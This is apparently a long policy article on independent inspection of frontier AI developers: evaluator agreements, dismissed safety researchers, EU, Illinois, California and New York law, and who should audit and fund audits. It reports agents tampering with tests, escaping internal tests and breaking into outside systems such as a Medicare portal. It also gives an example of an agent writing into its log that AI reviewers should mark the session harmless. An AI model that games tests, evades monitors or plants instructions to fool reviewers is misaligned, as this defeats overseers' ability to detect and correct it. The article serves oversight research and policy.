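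A request for attestation can also identify the person who spoke. If OpenAI has approved 20 employees for interviews and only three of them work on monitoring, a manager who receives a question about the monitor can make a good guess. Apollo could make guessing harder by asking OpenAI to confirm facts in batches that mix facts heard in conversation with facts found in documents.

### The two sets of terms compared

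The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, since these are the fullest that either company has offered in public.

| | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims |
| Limits on information | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Material outside the agreement, or that OpenAI withholds on technical, security or commercial grounds |
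| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | With approved staff; with others only after Apollo has informed OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo reaches its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
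| Facts heard from staff | No special rule reported | Attestation or independent proof |

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger in most respects. But Anthropic offered those terms only to METR, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised all four of its assessors that they can publish after redaction. Apollo also has the right to discuss redactions, whereas METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that redactions existed when they tested OpenAI's monitors in the summer.

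Google, Meta and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation. Google and Meta had also taken part in the four-company exercise of early 2026, which METR intends to repeat periodically. xAI has given METR access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not outline a policy. None of these steps commits the companies to permanent, employee-like access.

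### What METR asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published proposals for how outsiders should assess the alignment and monitoring of AI systems. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to tell the public about redactions and limits on access.

Mother Jones quotes the alignment proposal, which sets out a way to estimate the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. METR wrote that outsiders would ideally be able to use the developer's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would. This would include the training code and tools for simulating an agent's work.

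Those tools would let an evaluator test an explanation. Suppose METR finds that a model tampers with its tests in 2% of attempts, and suspects that it learned to do so from one badly designed task. Records from the training run could show that the tampering became common after that task appeared, but other things probably changed at the same time. With the training code and enough computing power, METR could repeat part of the run without the task and see whether the tampering still developed.

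OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The access OpenAI listed for METR includes checkpoints and records, but not the ability to repeat training. METR may therefore find a good deal of misbehaviour that OpenAI missed, but it will have more trouble proving what caused it.

Anthropic's terms are closer to the proposals, especially on redactions, though they may still fall short on private interviews. Encouraging employees to talk helps, but an employee with something awkward to report would want to know whether her manager will hear about it.

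Timely publication would be a change for both companies. Readers waited about ten weeks for a summary of the summer test at OpenAI, and in that time a company can replace both the model and the monitor.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Many safety researchers think it has not. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the messages OpenAI staff send each other on Slack. She asks readers to imagine an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

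Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not the September pledge.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a procedure for getting statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

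The lack of standards is a weak defence, although it explains why two companies might choose different terms. METR had published detailed proposals a month earlier, and Anthropic had shown that a developer could accept broader terms. Security is a better argument, because a company's chat messages probably contain passwords, unreleased research and details of employees' private lives. Giving four organisations access to all of them would create four new places from which they could leak. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting assessors search only the channels about the training runs they are examining.

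OpenAI may also be right that a first phase should start small. But an assessor who stays for four months, studies four claims and meets approved staff does not yet have employee-like access. The second phase will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions, especially if an assessor has published something unwelcome by then.

That last condition matters because evaluators may want to return. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood said they had edited the tone and emphasis of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

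### Three dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired said the company had given their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason. One of them, Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was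 his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the firing "pretextual". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

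Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied that any of the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

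"Went beyond" suggests that some of the alleged mishandling concerned that work. If so, the statement partly fits the reason Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them, although neither man accepts it as the real one. OpenAI hasn't published the messages or its investigation, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer can have good reasons to keep a personnel file private, but here privacy also leaves the company as the only party that can read most of the evidence.

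The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but it signed an agreement with METR six weeks later. They also feared that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is much harder to check. Korbak was unimpressed by the November agreements. He wrote that embedded auditing can work only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being "hired to do a specific job", and he called Altman's original promise an "awkward overpromise".

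### Why inspectors need to talk to staff

An inspector who reads everything he receives may still not know what else exists. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after noticing gaps in the data. Von Arx says employees "tell you what you're missing", and someone who worked with those logs every day might have pointed out the gaps at the start.

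Staff can also explain why something happened. For example, records may show that a team ignored an alert, and an engineer can explain that the same alert had been wrong 50 times that week. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR interviewed key employees and also used internal documents and written answers. In an interview, an evaluator can follow up on a vague answer, which is useful when a company's lawyers have carefully edited its written answers.

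Reading Slack would give an evaluator some of the information that employees might share in conversation, without relying on anyone to come forward. But it might not work for long, because employees who knew an outsider was reading their messages could move awkward discussions to the telephone. Similarly, a model may stop writing down its plans when a grader penalises them. Talking to employees has the advantage that they choose to share the information.

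The rules about who may talk to an evaluator can greatly affect what the evaluator learns. Suppose 500 people work on a model and five of them know about a serious fault. If the company approves 20 people for interviews without considering what they know, the chance that the list includes at least one of the five is about 19%. If anyone may instead approach the evaluator in confidence, and each of the five has a one in three chance of doing so, the chance that the evaluator hears about the fault rises to about 87%. But if the five have recently watched colleagues lose their jobs, and each has only a one in 20 chance of speaking, it falls to about 23%.

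These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could give evaluators access and still lose most of the benefit through one badly explained dismissal. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would help, if both groups could read it. For example, it could allow any discussion of safety tests and incidents but forbid staff to hand over passwords or model weights. OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies but hasn't said which ones, so their former colleagues can't easily tell which conversations with METR are safe.

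## What does the law require or allow?

California law protects some staff who report dangers, but probably not if they report them to METR. Since 1 January 2026, the state's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and they can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. METR is a private nonprofit, so an engineer who reported to it would need some other protection.

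The table compares the main laws and agreements. Only the European Union's AI Act clearly lets a public authority demand a model's internals.

| Instrument | Who inspects | What they may see | Who appoints them | May the company refuse? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office or independent experts | Documents, code, weights and hosting systems, up to an employee's access or more | The Commission | No, it risks a fine | No duty to publish an evaluation |
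| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access, sometimes with the chain of thought | The developer | It can decline to sign | Summaries, where they help to manage risk |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Evidence of whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The developer | It can't lawfully skip the audit | A summary of the audit |
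| California SB 53, since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nobody by right | Whatever the developer chooses to show | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | Yes | The developer's safety framework |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | An external auditor | No legal minimum | No legal rule | Yes | No legal duty |

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, and document and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

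The Commission can get internal data in two ways. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can request any information it needs to check that a provider is complying, which could include a log. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a Lawfare analysis, calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture". Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the information provided isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

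Article 92 mentions source code but specifies little else about what an evaluator may see. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. This access should be enough to read activations. The Commission can also demand every level of access the provider's employees have. Each demand must suit the purpose of the evaluation and include a deadline.

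The Commission can also make a provider switch off software that records what the inspectors open, if the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. But without that record, nobody could catch an inspector who read private material without a good reason. Sending the record to a custodian would be safer, and the regulation doesn't rule it out.

The Commission appoints any independent experts. It can invite applications, keep a standing list, choose members of its scientific panel or buy the work through a tender. To judge whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have agreements with the largest developers. The Commission would have to weigh those agreements, but the regulation does not automatically disqualify either organization. A provider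 can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement. The Commission can therefore both inspect a system and stop it, but it can separate these powers by leaving the inspection to outside experts, who have no power to stop it.

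The public may learn little from an evaluation, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation obliges the Commission to publish it, and the experts have to keep business secrets confidential. METR can see less at Anthropic than the Commission could demand, but it has a clearer right to tell the public what it found.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models and to document attempts to make them misbehave, but it doesn't explicitly require outsiders to do the work.

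The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply with the Act. A company that signs it explicitly commits to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show how it does so.

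According to the code, evaluators should get the access appropriate to their work, including activations and gradients where appropriate. Developers therefore have a good deal of discretion. For a test of deception, one company could provide activations and another only the chain of thought, and both could call the access appropriate. Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels to try to make the word more precise.

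The code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories promise to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the chain of thought where it exists. Again, they can leave out models similar to ones already shown to be safe. This access helps outside testers, but it covers only the reasoning a model writes in their own tests, not the reasoning from customers' sessions.

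### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission has mostly asked questions so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, including how providers used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The others went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data.

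Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may matter if a company refuses one. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems the office supervises, a company needn't answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, whose providers "shall supply" the information. A company might still argue that answering a simple request is voluntary, but the Commission could avoid the argument by issuing a formal decision.

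In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions. According to ECO, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

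Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

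OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some specialists therefore think it doesn't apply to models that broke out of internal tests. But according to a Commission official, the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

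The official's reading is reasonable, since an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer only part of an internal test. But a court would have to reconcile that reading with the exemption's wording. If the companies won, the Commission's powers would be weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders already know least about. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was running on an unreleased model.

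### Illinois will require audits

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, starting with whistleblower protections and a duty to make disclosures to the state. The safety framework and annual audit requirements begin a year later.

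The audit rule applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent third party to do the audit. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor must check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are any material gaps.

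How much an audit achieves therefore depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose one company's framework says that staff will review serious alerts "promptly", and another's says "within 24 hours". If both took three days, the auditor could show from a log that the second company had broken its promise, but would have to argue that the first had not been prompt. A company that wanted easy audits would have a reason to write a vague framework, but the auditor could report the vagueness as a material gap.

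MS Law Group says that developers must publish a summary of each audit and give regulators a redacted version. If the developer chose what to redact, even the regulator would depend on the company's judgement. The auditor's choice of what to put in the summary would then be especially important.

Illinois also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Developers must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the Medicare intrusion to tell Australia about it. But a duty to tell officials in Illinois wouldn't necessarily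 have helped the people running the portal.

### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new advanced model. They must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they can comply by reporting that they used none.

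California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly copied files from a government website might not meet any part of the definition.

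The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published safety frameworks and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Large developers have to register with the state, name a responsible contact and help pay for supervision, and Cooley notes that Illinois has a similar rule. The registration requirement does not cover auditors. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on New York's general labour law.

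Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405, as introduced, would have the state keep a register of AI auditors and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would let the Attorney General recognise private bodies that could certify a developer's models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Neither proposal would require an audit. A register could help a company find an auditor and help the public identify a bad one, but it gives nobody the right to read a developer's logs. SB 813's defence would have given developers a stronger reason to invite inspection, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

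### Why nobody can enforce the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

The Accord is voluntary, and Congress has not made it law. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring it, and a company can withdraw without breaking any law. NDTV Profit reported that Trump has called it "morally binding", which is a fairly accurate description of its force.

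A company could still get into legal trouble for lying about its compliance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it might have a case against a company that advertised an external audit it never had. The penalty would be for the false claim, and the company would still not have to let an auditor in.

A federal statute could create such an obligation, but the FRONTIER Act is a bill and would have no legal effect unless Congress passed it and the president signed it.

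### When a company refuses

Suppose that in June 2028 an AI agent working for a business customer breaks into a hospital's booking system and shuts it down for a day, and several patients miss treatment. The developer has kept the agent's chain of thought, and an inspector asks to read it. The developer refuses because the text would reveal trade secrets.

If the incident happened in the EU, an inspector working for himself would have no right to the text, but the Commission could demand it under Article 91 if it had appointed him. The research exemption wouldn't help the developer, since the model was already on the market. Trade secrecy wouldn't be a good reason to refuse either, because the Commission can receive secret material and protect it from other readers.

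If the developer still refused, the Commission could open proceedings and send its preliminary findings, and the developer would have at least 21 days to reply. Under Article 101, the Commission could then fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Suppose the company expected to lose €50 million in business and lawsuits if it handed over the text. A one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine would cost it €60 million on average, so handing over the text would be slightly cheaper. The company could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court could also increase it.

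A fine alone wouldn't produce the missing text. The Commission could try an Article 92 evaluation and demand the same access as the developer's engineers, who can open the stored log. The developer might reply that Article 92 gives access to a model, and that a record of one customer's session isn't part of it. Getting the existing record matters more here than getting access to the weights, because running the model again might not reproduce the original reasoning.

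Inspectors can read a model's chain of thought only if the company still has it. The AI Act requires developers to document serious incidents, but doesn't specifically require them to save the chain of thought. The Code of Practice goes further and calls for signatories to keep relevant incident data for at least five years. A company could still argue that the full chain of thought isn't relevant, although an agent's break-in would be hard to explain without it.

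In Illinois, the inspector would be the annual auditor, whom the developer had hired. The developer could say that the auditor's job was to check its framework, and that reading one transcript was outside that job. The auditor's best reply would be to point to a promise in the framework that he could check against the transcript. If the developer had promised that monitors read the reasoning of every agent and stop attempted break-ins, he could say that he was unable to confirm this without seeing what the monitor had read.

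If the developer still refused, the auditor could record the refusal in his report but couldn't fine anyone. According to Latham & Watkins, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that stood to lose about $50 million by handing over the text could decide that $1 million was worth paying to keep it private. Bad publicity or a lawsuit by the hospital might change that decision, and in a lawsuit a court could order the developer to produce the record.

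Under a voluntary agreement, the result would depend on the contract. METR's terms with Anthropic exclude customer data, so Anthropic could refuse to show METR this session without breaking the agreement. METR could ask for records of similar behaviour in Anthropic's internal use, and could tell readers that it hadn't seen the session. Under the White House Accord, an auditor could protest or resign, but the company would face no legal penalty for refusing.

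An engineer who had already read the chain of thought could go to the authorities instead. In the EU, she could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report infringements. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois might also protect her if her report met their conditions. She could tell investigators what the agent had written and where the developer stored it, so they would know which record to demand.

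## Who should hold the role, who should pay, and who checks the inspector?

A record is of little use unless someone competent can read it, and most laws and agreements so far let the developer choose that person. The realistic candidates are the company's internal auditors, a nonprofit evaluator, a commercial auditor, a government institute and an AI system. The table gives a rough judgement of each in its usual form.

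| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Legal authority | Capacity | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Knows the company; may lack AI specialists | Potentially everything | Weak, since the company employs it | None outside the company | Whatever the board will fund | Senior management |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Strong on AI | What its contract allows | No product to sell, but donors have interests | None | Small | Loss of access or grants |
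| Commercial auditor | Strong on audit methods, uneven on AI | What its contract allows | Weak if it sells the company other services | Only what an audit law gives it | Large | Loss of a client |
| Government institute | Strong on security, uneven elsewhere | By law or agreement | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Strong in the EU, weak elsewhere | Moderate at best | Ministers and yearly budgets |
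| AI system | Fast but unreliable | Whatever its user loads | Depends on who trained it | None | Very large | Its maker, and misleading text in the records |

### Auditors who report to the board

Companies in many industries employ internal auditors to check whether their controls work. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should do the same. In the usual scheme, the teams that build and run a product manage its risks, and risk and compliance specialists advise and question them. Internal auditors check both groups on behalf of the board.

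In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues worked out how an AI company could set up such a team. Its head, the Chief Audit Executive, would report directly to the board or its audit committee. Each year this executive would list the company's main risks, identify the controls meant to prevent each one, and propose which controls to examine. Once the board approved the plan, the auditors would check whether each control was well designed and worked in practice. They would report to management and the board, then follow up on the fixes.

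Some of these audits would examine the models, for instance by checking whether the company's tests reveal dangerous abilities. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest. Others would examine the systems around the models, such as logging and the response to alerts. The cheapest would examine how people make decisions, though these can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and its incident procedures but left known weaknesses unrepaired, which attackers exploited in 2017.

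An illustrative plan in the paper sets aside 100 days for the company's tests of hacking ability, 100 for the filters that block harmful output and 80 for incident response. In its sample finding, the company had deleted important data under its ordinary retention rule before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, perhaps 90 days, which would also have helped the team in the password example that deleted its logs after 30 days.

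Professional standards require auditors to reassess risks at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan, updated during the year, the minimum for an AI company, and they suggest focused reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. They favour a permanent audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Engineers who had helped design a control would have to complete a cooling-off period before auditing it.

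The best case for internal auditors is that they work at the company every day and can see more than any outside inspector. They can read customer data or staff messages without a new contract, and sensitive material stays inside the company. They could also help signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, which must make someone responsible for telling the board whether the company manages its systemic risks adequately.

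Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to be credible by itself. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture the auditors. Reporting to the board protects the auditors only if the directors are willing to disagree with the chief executive, and they may not be in a founder-controlled company. Internal reports also normally stay internal, so even a good audit team leaves the public hoping that the company will decide to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour. In a commentary for Fortune, Freedman (2026) argues that the public shouldn't be in that position.

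### Nonprofits, firms and governments

Nonprofit evaluators have the strongest record of finding things that developers missed or left out. For example, METR, which has no AI product to sell, noticed the miscounted survey answer at Anthropic. Their main weakness is that they are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI, with 21 to 50 of them at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The six people METR has placed at Anthropic would have been 12% to 29% of its staff at that time.

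A large commercial firm could recruit hundreds of inspectors and already knows how to document evidence, supervise junior staff and report to a board. It can also combine its auditors with outside AI specialists. But the firms best able to do this often have other business with the developers. Anthropic lists Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among the partners that help large companies use Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude has a reason not to tell them that Claude is dangerous.

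Accountants have faced this problem before. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the listed companies they audited and created a board to oversee those auditors.

A government institute doesn't need to win clients, can learn about secret threats from intelligence agencies, and may have legal powers. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while the American institute had far less money. The UK institute also publishes more than most of its counterparts.

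The objection that officials have little reason to check whether a model is loyal to their own superiors is strongest where the institute answers to a minister. Dillingham and colleagues would put their proposed evaluator in an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. In the meantime, they suggest that independent researchers start with the commercial versions, which many officials also use. Those tests would miss a loyalty trained only into a special government version.

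### An AI system as auditor

Of the five candidates, only an AI system could read everything. A person would need 2,500 hours to read the 30,000 transcripts, while many copies of a model might finish in an afternoon. The operator can also delete the AI's session when the work is done, so the AI needn't carry trade secrets into later work. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive for auditors to see.

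The AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation made serious mistakes, so somebody would have to measure how often an AI auditor fails. A company's custodian could do this by planting known faults in a copy of the log. If the AI found 40 of 50 planted faults, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. But people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so the detection rate for unfamiliar faults could be much lower.

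It is also difficult to make an AI auditor independent. If it came from the company under inspection, the company could have trained it to overlook certain things. A rival's model would avoid that conflict, but the rival might benefit from a harsh report. The records can also mislead an AI auditor. To hide something, an agent could write in its log that a supervisor had already approved the session and that AI reviewers should mark it harmless. A person would probably become suspicious, but a model might follow the instruction.

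The tools used for continuous automated auditing also need oversight, which creates what Gomez and colleagues, citing earlier work, call a potential "infinite regress". Even if a second AI checks the first, the chain of oversight still needs to end with a person who can be questioned, dismissed or sued. Current AI systems would be much more useful as an inspector's assistants than as the inspector.

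### Four ways to pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", in an interview reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The inspected company, donors, the industry as a whole or the state could pay the inspector, and each would bring a different kind of pressure.

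The simplest arrangement is for the inspected company to pay. It has the money, and the cost falls on the business that creates the risk. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The partnership isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

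Paying the auditor the same fee whatever it finds removes the most obvious incentive to report favorably, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Other business with the same client strengthens that incentive. If a firm earns $10 million a year from inspecting a developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the client by ten percentage points, the report would cost the firm an average of $1 million of a year's income. If the firm also earned $50 million a year from other work for the developer, the average loss would be $6 million.

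Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI evaluator that worked only for the largest developers could hardly meet that standard, because five clients paying equal amounts would each provide 20% of its fees.

An inspector funded by donations doesn't depend on fees from the company it inspects. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its Hugging Face report, although OpenAI supplied the AI that did most of the reading. METR also reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. It approved the final text of the summary of that review, but Anthropic could review and edit it, so even an unpaid evaluator may give the company some influence over what it publishes. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million. Anthropic would spend that much in a little over four months if it spread its planned billion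 dollars evenly over five years.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That addresses concerns about direct payment, but a donor can have a stake in an AI company without being one of its executives.

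Under an industry levy, every large developer would pay into a common fund. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on companies that together earn $100 billion a year would raise $100 million annually. The fund would protect inspectors best if it also assigned them to companies, since a company that chose its own inspector could pick a lenient one. If the companies controlled the fund, they could keep its budget small.

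Some evidence for this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some plants instead had auditors who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other people repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about what an AI agent was trying to do.

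If the state paid from taxes, inspectors would not have to please companies or donors, but a government could cut the budget of an inspector who embarrassed it. Anthropic says the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, which would mean replacing the arrangement it has just made with Accenture.

Brundage and colleagues also see promise in having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. They don't recommend any one model, since there is little evidence about how the alternatives work. But insurers might worry too little about the worst disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion.

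### The evaluators' letter

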